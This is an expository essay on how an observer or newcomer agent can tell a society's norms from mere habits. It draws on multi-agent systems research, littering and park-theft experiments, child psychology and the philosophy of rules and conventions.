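# Telling Normative from Merely Normal Behaviour in Observed Agent Societies

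## What a newcomer to a society can and cannot see

Norms are the standards of behaviour that members of a society hold one another to. Tipping the waiter is a norm in some countries, and keeping litter off the grass is one in most parks. Members of a society also share many habits that nobody requires, such as eating dinner at about seven. A newcomer sees both norms and habits simply as things people do, and has to work out which ones the locals would mind her not following. Philosophers, sociologists and psychologists have written about the difference between norms and habits for decades. Since about 2007, computer scientists have also studied it as norm identification, the task of working out a society's unstated norms from observation.

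The word "norm" is part of the trouble. *The Current State of Normative Agent-Based Systems* (Hollander and Wu, 2011) quotes a dictionary in which it can mean an authoritative standard, a principle of right action that binds the members of a group, an average, or a widespread practice. The sociologist Robin Williams, in his part of Williams and Gibbs's encyclopedia article *Norms*, excluded the average and treated a norm as a shared definition of desirable behaviour. What people in fact do, whatever the cause, can be called a "behavioural regularity". Williams also saw that the two are easy to confuse, because most people comply with a norm that works and so produce a marked regularity. But a regularity does not imply a norm, since it can also come from taste, convenience or the layout of a room.

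### Societies whose rules nobody wrote down

In computing, an agent is a program that chooses its own actions in some environment, and a multi-agent system is a set of interacting agents. Hollander and Wu treat these systems as one type of agent society. In the broad sense, an agent society is any group of people, animals or programs whose members act for themselves and respond to one another. The newcomer is an agent that has just arrived and does not yet know the society's norms.

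A newcomer will rarely find a rulebook, because nobody drew one up. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), social norms are the unplanned result of people's interactions, and some theorists compare them to a grammar, which also separates the acceptable from the unacceptable without anyone having designed it. Many norms cover matters too minor for any statute. Examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) include how close people may stand when talking and how loudly they may talk. Some norms apply only to certain people, such as those in leadership positions.

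In a closed system, where one team builds every agent, the team can write the rules into the agents. Most early work on norms in multi-agent systems made a similar assumption, that an agent got its norms from its designer, a leader or an institution. *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies* explains why this assumption fails in an open society, which agents can join and leave. A designer cannot list every norm that an agent may meet there, and the norms may change as the membership changes. Savarimuthu (2011), in *Mechanisms for norm emergence and norm identification in multi-agent societies*, adds that such societies can develop norms that no designer specified.

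In one of the paper's motivating scenarios, a new resident of Second Life, an online world where people move about as animated figures, flies to a virtual park and wants a drink from the fountain. She doesn't know whether she must buy a cup at the sponsor's booth or learn to make one, whether she may carry the drink into every part of the park, or where to put the empty cup. Even if she finds out, she won't know whether the same rules apply in the next park, or in this one on her next visit. Anyone who enters a community faces similar questions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on normative cognition, a newcomer has to recognise that some behaviours are governed by a norm, then infer what the rule is, whom it applies to and when, and what happens to those who break it. Children do much of this without being deliberately taught.

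The newcomer could ask another visitor, but to ask a useful question she needs a candidate norm, a possible norm that she is already weighing against what she has seen. Otherwise she is asking for a list of everything that one must and must not do in a park.

### Actions, reactions and what lies behind them

The two basic sorts of norm are prohibitions and obligations. A prohibition forbids an action, such as dropping a cup on the grass, and an obligation requires one, such as paying for the cup. Logicians who study the two add permission, which often marks an exception to a general rule. For example, a student may run out of a lecture if the building is on fire.

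A sanction is a reaction that penalises an agent for what it did or failed to do. The word sometimes covers rewards too, but on its own it usually means a penalty. *Norm Identification in Multi-agent Societies* (Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues, 2010) includes non-monetary penalties such as a worse reputation and the refusal of others to deal with the offender. It pays most attention to shouting and head-shaking, which it classes as signalling actions. These are observable acts that an onlooker can read as disapproval of somebody else's behaviour or, in the case of praise, as approval. Gossip also penalises people, but it is harder to observe because it usually happens where neither the offender nor the newcomer can hear it.

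A signalling action, such as a sanction, can show an onlooker that someone objected without showing what they objected to. *Internal agent architecture for norm identification*, by Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues, gives an example from a simulated park. Agent C, who can see only a few squares of a grid, records five events in order: A eats, A drops litter, B moves, A moves, B sanctions A. C cannot tell which of A's actions B objected to, and would be wrong to assume it was the most recent one, moving. B may also have objected to something A failed to do, in which case the record contains no entry for the offence. This is why obligations, such as tipping, are harder to detect than prohibitions, such as the one against littering.

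Even that record includes information a real newcomer would not have. Its fifth entry is already labelled "sanction", whereas a newcomer hears a raised voice and has to decide whether it expressed anger, a warning or a greeting across the room. Savarimuthu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that recognising a sanction is difficult, and they assume that the agent can already do it, perhaps from past experience.

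A newcomer can observe actions, their order and the reactions to them, but not the attitudes and reasons that a norm largely consists of. An agent that shouts at another for littering may do so because the whole park abhors litter, or because it alone does. In Savarimuthu et al. (2010), the park starts with no norm, only a few agents who personally object to littering, and their first shouts look exactly like the enforcement of an established rule.

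Compliance is just as hard to interpret. A customer who leaves coins on the table may be grateful, afraid of a scene, or acting out of habit, and an observer sees the same coins in each case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on social norms gives the example of toothbrushing, which is very widespread but a poor candidate for a norm because people do it whether or not they expect others to. The entry also cites Colin Turnbull's 1972 study of the Ik, a hunting and gathering people who were then starving. Turnbull reported that they hunted alone to avoid having to share the catch and went out of their way to avoid receiving gifts. An observer who counted acts of sharing would have found few and might have concluded that the Ik had no norm of sharing. But their efforts to avoid situations that called for sharing are hard to explain unless the norm still influenced them.

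### A café with a hundred customers

In an invented example, a newcomer watches 100 customers in a café. Of these, 95 sit by the window, and nobody reacts to the 5 who do not. Only 60 leave a tip, and the waiter shouts at 10 of the other 40.

If the newcomer takes the most frequent behaviour for the norm, it concludes that the café requires customers to sit by the window, while tipping, which 60 per cent of them do, looks optional. If it watches for reactions instead, it rules out the window seat, because nothing happened to the five people who did not sit there, and notices that someone shouted only when a customer did not tip.

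Watching reactions gives the better answer here, but ten shouts do not prove that the café has a norm of tipping. Thirty customers left no tip and heard nothing, and the only person who shouted was the waiter, who lost money when customers did not tip. How strongly the shouts support a norm also depends on how often this waiter would shout at people if there were no such norm, which the newcomer does not know.

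Copying the majority is a respectable policy for a newcomer, and some theorists of cultural evolution think that human minds evolved a bias towards it. In this café, a newcomer that copied the majority would sit by the window and leave a tip, and nobody would complain. Confusing habits with norms starts to matter when copying becomes difficult. If the window tables are full, a newcomer that believes in a window norm waits at the door or goes away hungry. If it is short of change, it may well skip the tip, which looks less binding than sitting by the window. It might also scold somebody for sitting at the back, and so start enforcing a rule that the café does not have.

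### What a society requires and what one ought to do

Even if the newcomer has correctly concluded that the café's customers have to tip, whether it ought to tip is a different question. The word "normative" tends to hide the difference because people use it both for what a society treats as required and for what one really ought to do. Philosophers find the same ambiguity in the word "morality". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality*, it can refer to a code of conduct that a society or group puts forward, or to the code that all rational persons would put forward under specified conditions.

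Enough watching and asking can establish what a society treats as required, but it does not by itself establish what anyone ought to do. The people in this café require one another to tip, and that is a fact about them, like the fact that they speak Portuguese. Many norms are harmful or inefficient, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on social norms gives discriminatory norms against women and minorities as an example. An accurate report that such a norm exists does not show that the discrimination is right. People can also have obligations that their society does not enforce. A person ought to help an injured stranger even in a town where nobody would object to walking past.

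Getting from "they require it here" to "I ought to do it" takes a further premise, for instance that guests should respect the house rules unless the rules hurt somebody. In the café example, most people would readily accept that premise, but a newcomer can't establish it by counting tips or shouts. The agent architecture of Savarimuthu and colleagues similarly uses one component to infer the norm and another to decide whether to follow it, after weighing it against the agent's personal norm.

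### How the question reached computing

Computer scientists had simulated the emergence of norms for years before they asked how an agent might recognise one. In many of these simulations, each agent learns whichever strategy works best for it, and the researchers use "norm" for the strategy the population settles on. *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies* objects that such agents have no notion that others expect a behaviour of them, so the simulations leave out violations, their detection and their punishment. Much of what emerged was convention, a regularity that each member prefers to follow as long as the others do, such as driving on one side of the road.

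Andrighetto, Campennì and colleagues (2007), in *On the Immergence of Norms*, described a module that allows an agent to recognise existing norms and conform to them. In *Normal = Normative?*, Andrighetto, Campennì and colleagues (2009) reported simulations in which agents with a module for telling what a norm is could form new norms regardless of which actions were most frequent. Cecconi, Andrighetto and Conte, in *How Social Norms Can Make the World More Regular and Better*, asked whether social norms differ from regularities that arise among entities with no grasp of norms.

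In the same years, Savarimuthu and colleagues at the University of Otago studied the problem from the newcomer's side. They started with sanctions, because an agent that sees one has a reason to look for a norm. By 2011, Hollander and Wu had listed recognising norms among the abilities that any normative agent must have. They wrote that the agent should infer the norms of others from observation and interaction, without confusing them with individual rules and constraints.

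## What is common and what is approved

The newcomer in the café had to distinguish what the customers did from what they required of one another. Psychologists call both of these norms. A descriptive norm is what most people do, and an injunctive norm is what most people approve or disapprove of. Each term also covers what somebody believes the norm to be. Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, argued that research on norms had given mixed results partly because researchers had not separated the two. In their account, people follow descriptive norms because what everyone is doing is probably sensible, and injunctive norms because they expect others to approve or disapprove.

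A descriptive norm is a behavioural regularity, or a belief about one, and nobody is required to conform to it. An injunctive norm is much closer to a norm in the full sense, but it concerns approval, which is weaker than requirement. Most people approve of running a marathon for charity, but nobody scolds a neighbour for not running one. *Young children conform more to norms than to preferences* distinguishes a norm's generality, meaning that it applies to all members of the group, from its force, meaning that members want one another to follow it and are willing to enforce it. A survey of only what people approve of will pick up some things, like running a marathon, that have no force.

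Crossing how common a behaviour is with whether people require it gives four cases. The examples below come from an imaginary town.

| | People require it | People do not require it |
|---|---|---|
| **Most people do it** | Common and required: queueing at the bus stop. Almost everyone does it, and the others complain about anyone who pushes in. | Common but not required: eating dinner at about seven. Almost everyone does it, and nobody minds a household that eats at nine. |
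| **Many people do not do it** | Required but often breached: picking up after one's dog. Plenty of owners leave the mess, and passers-by glare at them. | Neither: whistling on the way to work. Few people do it, and nobody expects it of the rest. |

An observer who only counted would be right about the queue and the whistling but, as in the café, wrong about the other two.

Prohibitions fit the same table if they are entered as refraining from the forbidden act. Refraining from theft, for example, is both common and required. An observer that lists only the things people do will miss that entry and may class stealing with whistling, as something rare that nobody demands.

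### Litter on the floor of a parking garage

Littering is useful for separating the two kinds of norm because nearly everyone disapproves of it, but the amount of litter varies a great deal from place to place. An experimenter can therefore change how common littering seems without changing whether people approve of it.

Cialdini and colleagues ran their first experiment in a hospital parking garage, where 139 visitors returned to their cars to find a large handbill under the windscreen wiper. The garage had no bins, so drivers had to either take the handbill with them or drop it. The researchers had either cleaned the floor beforehand or covered it with handbills, sweet wrappers, cigarette butts and paper cups. In the littered garage, 41 per cent of visitors dropped the handbill, compared with 11 per cent in the clean one.

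The researchers also had a stranger drop a handbill on the floor in front of some of the visitors, to make them notice the state of the floor. Of the visitors who saw this, 54 per cent littered in the dirty garage and 6 per cent in the clean one. When the stranger just walked past, the figures were 32 and 14 per cent. Simple imitation doesn't explain the 6 per cent, because it would have increased littering in the clean garage too. But the fall from 14 to 6 per cent was not statistically significant by itself.

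Cialdini and colleagues looked for the same dip in two more places. On a path in an amusement park, 18 per cent of visitors dropped a handbill when the path was clean, 10 per cent when one handbill already lay there, and about 40 per cent when the path was dirtiest. The dip was again not statistically significant. It was significant in the third experiment, by the mailboxes of a women's dormitory, where 484 residents found a flier in their post. When the floor was clean, 10.7 per cent of them littered, compared with 3.6 per cent when the only litter was a hollowed-out watermelon rind and 26.7 per cent when the floor was fully littered.

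It may still be unreliable. *Social Norms*, a chapter published by FORRT, a network for open and reproducible research, describes a replication by Bergquist and colleagues (2021). They confirmed that the cleanliness of a setting affects how much people litter, but found that even a single piece of litter can lead people to drop their own.

These experiments varied only what other people appeared to have done. Cialdini and colleagues got the idea of adding a sign of disapproval on a windy day, when the scattered litter in the garage blew into a neat line against an inside wall. Almost nobody littered that day after the stranger dropped a handbill, although most people in the same condition had done so on earlier days. The researchers suspected that visitors thought someone had swept the litter into a line, and therefore that somebody objected to it.

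They tested this on 127 more hospital visitors. The floor held either scattered litter or litter that the researchers had swept into three large piles. When the stranger dropped a handbill, 45 per cent of visitors littered among the scattered rubbish and only 18 per cent near the piles. When the stranger just walked by, the figures were 33 and 29 per cent, which is not a reliable difference.

This experiment is the most instructive one for a newcomer. Both conditions had plenty of litter, so an observer would have estimated much the same rate of littering in each. The piles were also a sign that somebody had reacted to the litter, and visitors behaved differently once something had made them look. The windy day is also a warning, because nobody had swept anything.

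Visitors may also have held back because a person who litters beside a neatly swept pile looks particularly bad, and they did not want to resemble him. To rule this out, Cialdini and colleagues ran a last experiment in which nobody littered in front of the subjects. They put a handbill with one of five messages on the car of each of 259 library patrons. Of the patrons whose handbill asked them not to litter, 10 per cent dropped it. The share rose to 15 per cent for a message about recycling, 18 per cent for one about switching off lights, 22 per cent for one about voting and 25 per cent for one about visiting an art museum. Patrons littered less the more closely students in a separate survey had related the message's subject to the norm against littering. This trend was significant, but only the litter and art messages differed significantly from each other.

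The experiments separate the two kinds of norm less cleanly than their design suggests. Cialdini and colleagues could not measure what people in a garage were thinking about. They conceded that one piece of litter on a clean floor may have reminded people that society objects to littering, in which case the injunctive norm influenced behaviour in the earlier experiments too. They were more confident about the swept piles and the library, where they could see no plausible explanation that didn't involve disapproval.

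### Four signs in the Petrified Forest

Public bodies often try to stop a behaviour by announcing how common it is. Signs at Arizona's Petrified Forest National Park warned that people were stealing 14 tons of petrified wood a year, mostly one small piece at a time. Cialdini, Demaine and colleagues (2006), in *Managing social norms for persuasive impact*, suspected that visitors also learn from such a warning that stealing is common.

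Researchers placed signs at the start of three paths in the park and rotated four messages among them over five weekends, with 2,655 visitors taking part. Two messages were requests, and two described what earlier visitors had done. In each two-hour block, the researchers laid 20 marked pieces of wood along each path and afterwards counted how many were gone. The piece counts in the table are calculated from the published rates.

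| Message on the sign | Marked pieces taken | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Please don't remove the wood | 5 of 300 | 1.67% |
| Please leave the wood in the park | 16 of 300 | 5.33% |
| Many past visitors have removed wood | 19 of 240 | 7.92% |
| The vast majority of past visitors have left the wood | 15 of 300 | 5.00% |

Visitors took significantly less wood after the request not to remove it and significantly more after the message about past thieves, in each case compared with the other three messages combined. Cialdini and colleagues concluded that when a bad behaviour is common, a campaign should stress that people disapprove of it and avoid mentioning how common it is.

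The advice is sensible, but the experiment supports it less firmly than its fame suggests. The most direct test of a descriptive norm is to compare the sign saying that many visitors took wood with the sign saying that most left it. Theft rates were 7.92 and 5.00 per cent, and the difference was not significant. The experiment also had no paths without a sign, so it cannot show whether the message about thieves increased theft or only discouraged it less than the others did. A separate field experiment, *Reducing and understanding petrified wood theft at Petrified Forest National Park*, recorded a theft rate of 2.1 per cent in its control condition. That rate is a poor substitute for the missing condition because the experiment had its own procedure, though by comparison three of the four signs would look harmful.

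The numbers are also small. The best and worst signs differed by 14 pieces of wood, and the statistical tests treated every piece as a separate event, although one family can take several. The request "please don't remove" comes from the people who run the park, so it suggests that they disapprove of theft but leaves open whether other visitors do. Similarly, swept litter may not show that people disapprove of littering, since a cleaner may sweep a floor because it is their job.

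Together, the experiments are still good evidence that what people do and what they approve of can influence behaviour in opposite directions. They also show one way a behaviour can become common without anyone requiring it. People littered more where others seemed to have littered, and each dropped handbill made the floor a little dirtier for the next person. Littering could become common in such a garage even while almost everyone disapproved of it.

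### How people get from "common" to "required"

Even as young children, people separate what is common from what is approved much less carefully than psychologists' definitions do. *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* (Schmidt, Butler and colleagues, 2016) reports two experiments, each with 48 three-year-olds in Germany. While a puppet slept, an adult pulled some objects out of a bag and did something arbitrary with them, such as pushing one along with the flat end of another. The puppet then woke up and achieved much the same result in a different way. This happened four times with different objects, and the researchers counted the rounds in which the child protested.

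The adult demonstrated the action to a third of the children. Another third noticed a stranger at the next table doing it on purpose, and the rest saw the stranger do it by accident and say "Oops!" The children protested an average of 1.56 times after the demonstration, 1.13 times after the deliberate action and 0.38 times after the accident. In the second experiment, the objects were junk, such as bark and crumpled paper, which the adult took from a rubbish bag. The children protested less overall, but the pattern was the same, with averages of 0.94, 0.81 and 0.19. In both experiments, the difference between the accident and the other two conditions was significant, with a medium effect size.

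Nobody had told these children that there was a right way to push a piece of bark. They had seen one person do it once, so they had no regularity to go on either. Schmidt and colleagues call three-year-olds "promiscuous normativists", which is a little strong for the data. Even after a deliberate action, the children let most of the puppet's deviations pass, which the researchers thought might be shyness. The researchers also counted more than talk of right and wrong as "protest". They included "Not like this!" and telling an adult that the puppet was doing it differently, which a child might say out of surprise. The accident condition rules out the explanation that the children simply enjoyed correcting a puppet, because they would then have corrected it equally often in all three conditions. Schmidt and colleagues accept that children cannot be treating every deliberate action as a rule.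 They think the tendency appears when an action is arbitrary and has no visible purpose beyond itself.

Regularities in a group have a similar effect on somewhat older children. In *So it is, so it shall be* (Roberts, Gelman and Ho, 2016), children aged 4 to 13 and a group of adults heard about two invented peoples, Hibbles and Glerks, who differed in morally neutral ways such as what they ate. The participants then judged individuals who did or did not behave like the rest of their group. The children thought it bad for a Hibble to behave like a Glerk, according to *Kids think stereotypes reflect how world should be*, a University of Michigan news release on the research. The tendency weakened with age, and the adults did not share it. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (Heyes, 2023) describes children who had heard only that a certain kind of music was common in a group. They disapproved of a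 member who listened to something else, and gave reasons such as "that's not allowed".

When participants in the study by Roberts and colleagues had seen a pattern in just one individual, they generally accepted others who departed from it. This seems to conflict with the results for the three-year-olds, for whom one action by one adult could be enough. The children in the two studies differed in age and in the evidence they had. A Hibble who eats something may just like it, while an adult who handles a strange object may know how it works. It is hard to say which difference matters without an experiment that varies age and evidence separately.

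Other research suggests that people mostly keep this habit as they grow up, although the adults in Roberts's study might suggest otherwise. In *Bidirectional associations between descriptive and injunctive norms*, Eriksson, Strimling and Coultas (2015) first used the implicit association test, which measures how quickly people sort words when two categories share a response key. Fast sorting indicates that people link the categories, and the participants strongly linked "common" with "moral". In further experiments, participants who learned that a behaviour was common tended to infer that people ought to do it. Participants also tended to infer what people commonly do from what they ought to do.

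Eriksson and colleagues also found that people tended to mix up information about what is common and what is approved when they recalled it later. A newcomer who asks a local may therefore be misled, because a local who once learned that most customers sit by the window may sincerely remember that customers are supposed to sit there.

In nine experiments, Lindström, Jangard and colleagues (2018), in *The Role of a "Common Is Moral" Heuristic*, consistently found that the commonness of a behaviour changes how moral people judge it to be. According to a later summary by Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2024), in *People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs*, people judged both selfish and generous behaviour to be more moral when it was common than when it was rare. This is harder to explain away than a result about generosity alone, because people have an independent reason to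 dislike selfish behaviour.

The association also appears outside the laboratory. *The common-is-moral association is stronger among less religious people* uses survey answers from more than 35,000 people in 31 countries, who rated how frequent and how justified eight questionable behaviours were, including cheating on taxes and having casual sex. People who thought a behaviour was more frequent than others did tended to think it more justified, and each person tended to excuse the behaviours they thought most widespread. The causal direction is uncertain, because a person who cheats on their taxes has a motive to believe both that everyone does it and that it does little harm.

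Deutchman and colleagues avoided this problem by having the same people rate behaviours twice. Across six studies, 2,671 participants read short descriptions of behaviour and rated how far others approved of it, how moral it was and whether they would do it themselves. The researchers then told them that either 20 or 80 per cent of people did it, and asked for the ratings again. Ratings rose after the higher figure and fell after the lower one, and the rise was larger than the fall. The participants were online volunteers judging a limited set of descriptions, and they may not act as they said they would.

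Participants revised their views more about fairness and conventional matters, such as what to wear, than about harming people or personal preferences. They also revised their views of what others consider moral more readily than their own moral views. Both results suggest that people do not automatically treat common behaviour as required. If 80 per cent of people prefer a certain food, that is weak evidence that anyone requires others to eat it. People who already have firm views about harm have little reason to think better of a harmful act because it is common.

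### How much commonness proves

Schmidt and colleagues describe the three-year-olds as committing the is-ought fallacy, the error of deriving how things ought to be from how they are. A child who concludes that pushing the bark some other way really is wrong makes this error. A newcomer who concludes that the locals probably require a common behaviour is inferring one fact about them from another, which may be weak reasoning but is not a fallacy. Norms make behaviour common, so a common behaviour is more likely than a rare one to have a norm behind it.

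Commonness is evidence that a behaviour is required, but the evidence is weaker when more behaviours are common for other reasons. Suppose a newcomer could notice 200 behaviours in a town. The townspeople require 20 of them, and 18 of those 20 are common because most people comply. Another 60 behaviours are common but not required. The newcomer then sees 78 common behaviours, of which 18, or 23 per cent, are required, compared with 10 per cent of all 200. A newcomer that treated every common behaviour as required would still be wrong about 60 of the 78. If only 6 of the unrequired behaviours were common, it would be wrong about 6 of 24, and copying the town's habits would be a decent way to learn its rules.

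Real towns are probably closer to the first case, since people also behave alike out of habit, because they all want to stay dry in the rain, or because only one door is open. They also imitate each other, as in the littered garage. A norm can exist alongside any of these causes. For example, club members who sit in the same chairs out of habit may come to resent a guest who takes the wrong one. But where one of these causes would be enough to produce the behaviour, the number of people who do it is little evidence of a norm.

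People may overlook some causes of a common behaviour when they infer that it is required. In five studies with 629 children and adults, Tworek and Cimpian (2016) found evidence that this inference comes from a bias in how people explain regularities. Asked why people give roses on Valentine's Day, for instance, someone may point to a quality of the roses, such as their beauty, and overlook history or advertising. Giving roses then looks like a good thing to do. Someone who reasons this way may identify a real norm, but only by luck, because they haven't considered what people demand of one another.

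The inference also leads to the wrong kind of conclusion. "Roses make a good present" is an opinion about roses, but a norm of giving them exists only if people would think less of someone who came without them. Experiments on "common is moral" do not always separate such opinions from norms. A participant who calls a common behaviour more moral may be reporting their own judgement or their guess about other people's, and only the guess bears on whether a norm exists. Deutchman and colleagues asked about each separately, which makes their results more useful here than a single rating of how moral a behaviour is.

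A mistaken inference from commonness can also become true if enough people act on it, so such mistakes may be one way a society acquires norms. The three-year-olds corrected the puppet for breaking a rule they had made up themselves. If enough newcomers to the café concluded that customers must sit by the window, and frowned at anyone who sat elsewhere, the café would soon have that norm, and later arrivals would be right to infer it. In a 2017 notice from Karolinska Institutet, Björn Lindström suggested that the "common is moral" heuristic could help explain why moral attitudes change over time.

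## What makes a behaviour normative

Suppose the café acquires a norm of sitting by the window. Most customers already sat there, so something other than where they sit must have changed, and theorists disagree about what. Some look at practice, especially how people react to a customer who sits at the back. Others look at what the customers now believe, expect or prefer. Which side is right determines what a newcomer should look for and, in a few cases, whether there is a norm at all.

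### Hart on habits and rules

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the best-known account that starts from practice in *The Concept of Law* (1961). He was arguing against John Austin, who held that law consists of the orders of a sovereign, and defined a sovereign as someone most people habitually obey. In chapter four, *Sovereign and Subject*, Hart imagined a country ruled by a king called Rex. The country has a habit of obeying Rex only in the sense that most subjects each have that habit, just as they might each go to the tavern on Saturday nights.

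Adams (2021) explains in *Practice and Theory in The Concept of Law* that habit no longer accounts for the king's authority once Rex dies and Rex II succeeds him. Nobody has had time to form a habit of obeying Rex II, yet his first order is already law. People must therefore have accepted a rule about the succession while Rex was still alive. In the chapter after the Rex example, *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, Hart concluded that no combination of orders, obedience, habits and threats yields the idea of a rule.

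Hart named three differences between sharing a habit and accepting a rule, all of which appear in a bus queue. First, people share a habit as long as their behaviour converges, but people who accept a rule also treat deviation as a fault and criticise it. Second, they count the deviation itself as a good reason for the criticism, so "You pushed in" is a complete complaint even if nobody mentions the delay. Third, at least some of them regard the behaviour as a standard for the whole group, which Hart called the internal aspect of rules. His chess players all move the queen in the same way, but each also "has views" about how everyone should move it.

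Kaplan (2021), in *In Defense of Hart's Supposedly Refuted Theory of Rules*, illustrates the attitude with pedestrians. Most people walk across a street rather than skip, and an onlooker who sees somebody skipping is merely surprised. Most people also cross at the crosswalk, but an onlooker may disapprove of somebody who doesn't. The disapproval need not be moral: a dinner guest who passes the port to the right may break a rule without doing anything the others think immoral.

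Kaplan reduces the theory to two conditions: enough members of a group regularly do something, and enough of them take this attitude to the pattern. In 1971 G. J. Warnock offered a counterexample that most philosophers who discuss it still think decisive. In its baseball version, batters leave the field after three strikes, and fielders move closer when a weak batter comes up. Spectators disapprove of a batter who refuses to leave and of a fielder who stays back, so both patterns seem to meet the conditions, but only the batter has broken a rule, while the fielder has just played badly.

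Kaplan describes a reply that Matthew Kramer and Leslie Green each made in 1999. They accept that there is an unwritten rule about good play for the fielder too, and say it seems not to be a rule only because baseball's rulebook is so precise. Adams prefers to say that reasons and rules guide people differently. A pedestrian steps back further from the kerb for a lorry than for a small car, because the reason for stepping back varies with the danger, whereas a "don't walk" sign applies in the same way whatever is coming.

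Adams's reply is more useful to a newcomer, who can check it. Spectators who groan only when staying back might let in a run are judging tactics. If they would still groan at a fielder who stayed back for an excellent reason, they are probably applying a rule. The check is imperfect because many rules have exceptions for excellent reasons.

Ronald Dworkin raised the opposite objection. A vegetarian in a society of meat-eaters can claim that everyone has a duty not to kill animals, although nobody around her practises such a rule. Adams replies, using a distinction from Derek Parfit, that she is talking about what people have moral reason to do, not what their society's rules require.

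Adams also doubts that Hart meant to say what rules are. He reads Hart as explaining only how a group that accepts a rule differs from one that shares a habit. Adams thinks Hart was mistaken to accept the label "practice theory" in a postscript published after his death. This dispute hardly matters for norm identification, because the newcomer's question is whether the locals accept a rule or share a habit.

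### Shared classifications and conventional sanctions

Hart said little about how criticism holds a rule in place when no authority enforces it. Gillian Hadfield and Barry Weingast took up that problem in *What Is Law?* (2012). Their model has no police, so ordinary people have to punish wrongdoers themselves, for instance by refusing to trade with a cheat. A boycott works only if enough people join it, and they may disagree about who counts as a cheat. They therefore need a shared classification of conduct as wrongful or not. Once everyone knows the classification, each person can punish with some confidence that the others will too.

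Medieval Iceland had an arrangement of this kind. Courts decided who was guilty, but private citizens had to collect the fines. A victim too weak to collect could sell the claim to somebody stronger. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) describes this system, citing Hadfield and Weingast.

Hadfield and Weingast were explaining legal order, in which an institution such as a court classifies conduct. One objection to extending their account to all norms is that no court rules on tipping or on how close to stand. A defender can reply that people can also come to classify conduct alike through custom, by copying how others reacted last time. Leibo and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, think norms work roughly this way.

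Leibo and colleagues call a behaviour normative when a conventional pattern of sanctioning that holds across much of society encourages it or discourages the alternative. Sanctioning here includes praise as well as penalties, and even gossip that the offender never hears. Following the philosopher Ruth Millikan, they call a pattern conventional when people reproduce it because of the weight of precedent. For example, people say "hello" on the telephone because others do, though another word would have worked as well.

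To make "weight of precedent" exact, they imagine editing an agent's memory. Let *o* be a situation, such as a ringing telephone, and *a* the usual response. Let *m* be the agent's memory, and *m′* the same memory after somebody has replaced every instance of *a* in such situations with a different action, *a′*. In simplified notation, the agent is sensitive to convention if

$p(a \mid o, m') < p(a \mid o, m)$ and $p(a \mid o, m') < p(a' \mid o, m')$.

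In words, the edit makes the old response less likely than it was, and less likely than the new one. For example, replacing all of an agent's memories of "hello" with memories of "duck duck duck" would make it start greeting people with "duck duck duck". A fuller version of the definition also requires the new response to become more likely as the share of edited memories grows.

They define sensitivity to sanctions similarly. An agent is sensitive if adding a memory of somebody disapproving when someone did *a* makes the agent less likely to do *a*. The memory may be of a stranger's telling-off or of a story about one.

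The definition requires a convention in how people react to a behaviour, but the behaviour itself need not be conventional. Good woodworking is normative because people praise it, but carpenters would make sturdy joints even without precedent, since bad ones fall apart. The matching threads on nuts and bolts are conventional, but manufacturers don't need anyone's disapproval to stick to them. Driving on the correct side of the road is both conventional and normative.

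Leibo and colleagues conjecture that a newcomer who joins such a population will adopt its norms, provided the newcomer can tell which actions are sanctions. This is a demanding condition, because they also hold that the signs of disapproval are conventional. For example, the anthropologist Jean Briggs, who lived with Inuit people in northern Canada, misunderstood repeated warnings against showing emotion in public. Her hosts had to use stronger and stronger sanctions before she understood.

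The definition also allows two opposite behaviours to be normative at once, because it requires only that at least one widespread convention favour each behaviour. If the police fine drivers who speed, and other drivers flash their lights at anyone who keeps to the limit, then speeding and not speeding may both be normative. It is fair to reply that societies do make conflicting demands and that a definition should allow for them, but a new driver still couldn't use this definition to decide how fast to go.

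### Brandom's objections

Robert Brandom, in *Making It Explicit* (1994), raised two difficulties for any attempt to explain norms in terms of regularities and sanctions. One is that any finite record of behaviour fits many different rules. Suppose the newcomer describes each café visit by five yes-or-no facts, such as whether the customer tipped, ate a meal or came on a weekday. That gives 32 possible kinds of visit, and a rule classes each kind as allowed or forbidden. If she has seen how the café treats 20 kinds, 12 remain, and 2¹², or 4,096, rules fit everything she has seen. When a customer makes one of the 12 kinds of visit she hasn't seen, some of those rules forbid it and others allow it.

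Observing sanctions instead of behaviour leaves the same difficulty, because a finite record of sanctions also fits more than one rule. For example, if people shouted at ten customers who did not tip, the rule could be "always tip" or "tip until the end of the year".

Brandom's other difficulty is that a sanction can be a mistake. Suppose the waiter shouts at a woman because he missed the tip she left under her saucer. If breaking the norm just means provoking a shout, she broke it, which is absurd. We could count only correct sanctions, but we then have to explain what makes a sanction correct. If the waiter's shouting is correct because nobody punishes him for it, the same problem returns, since the other customers may be wrong to let him off, and this leads to a regress. Brandom concluded that we cannot explain norms entirely in non-normative terms.

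Leibo and colleagues could reply that, on their account, people learn from precedent what to sanction and how, so the chain ends in a shared way of continuing a pattern rather than in another rule. They also assume that a newcomer completes patterns much as the locals do, which would explain why people rarely consider the other 4,095 rules. But this explains why people agree, not what would make them right, which was Brandom's question. If everyone in the café began shouting at people who hide tips under saucers, precedent alone could not show that the shouting was a mistake.

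An observer often doesn't need to settle that. She wants to know which rule the locals would apply, and a good guess about which cases they see as similar may be enough. She can also watch for corrections. If another customer points to the coins in the saucer and the waiter apologises, both are treating his shout as wrong under a rule.

### Lewis on conventions

David Lewis's *Convention* (1969) is the usual starting point for accounts based on agents' mental states. When two drivers meet on a road without traffic laws, either side will do as long as both choose the same one, so each tries to do what the other expects. Lewis called a regularity a convention when almost everyone follows it, expects the others to follow it, and prefers that any one more person follow it given that almost everyone does. There must also be an alternative that people would have preferred in the same way if almost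 everyone had followed that instead. All this has to be common knowledge, meaning that people know it, know that the others know it, and so on.

A convention in this sense needs no enforcement, because a driver who keeps left among people who keep right endangers himself. Lewis nevertheless thought conventions tend to be norms as well. Drivers expect and want each other to keep right, so they will think badly of anyone who doesn't.

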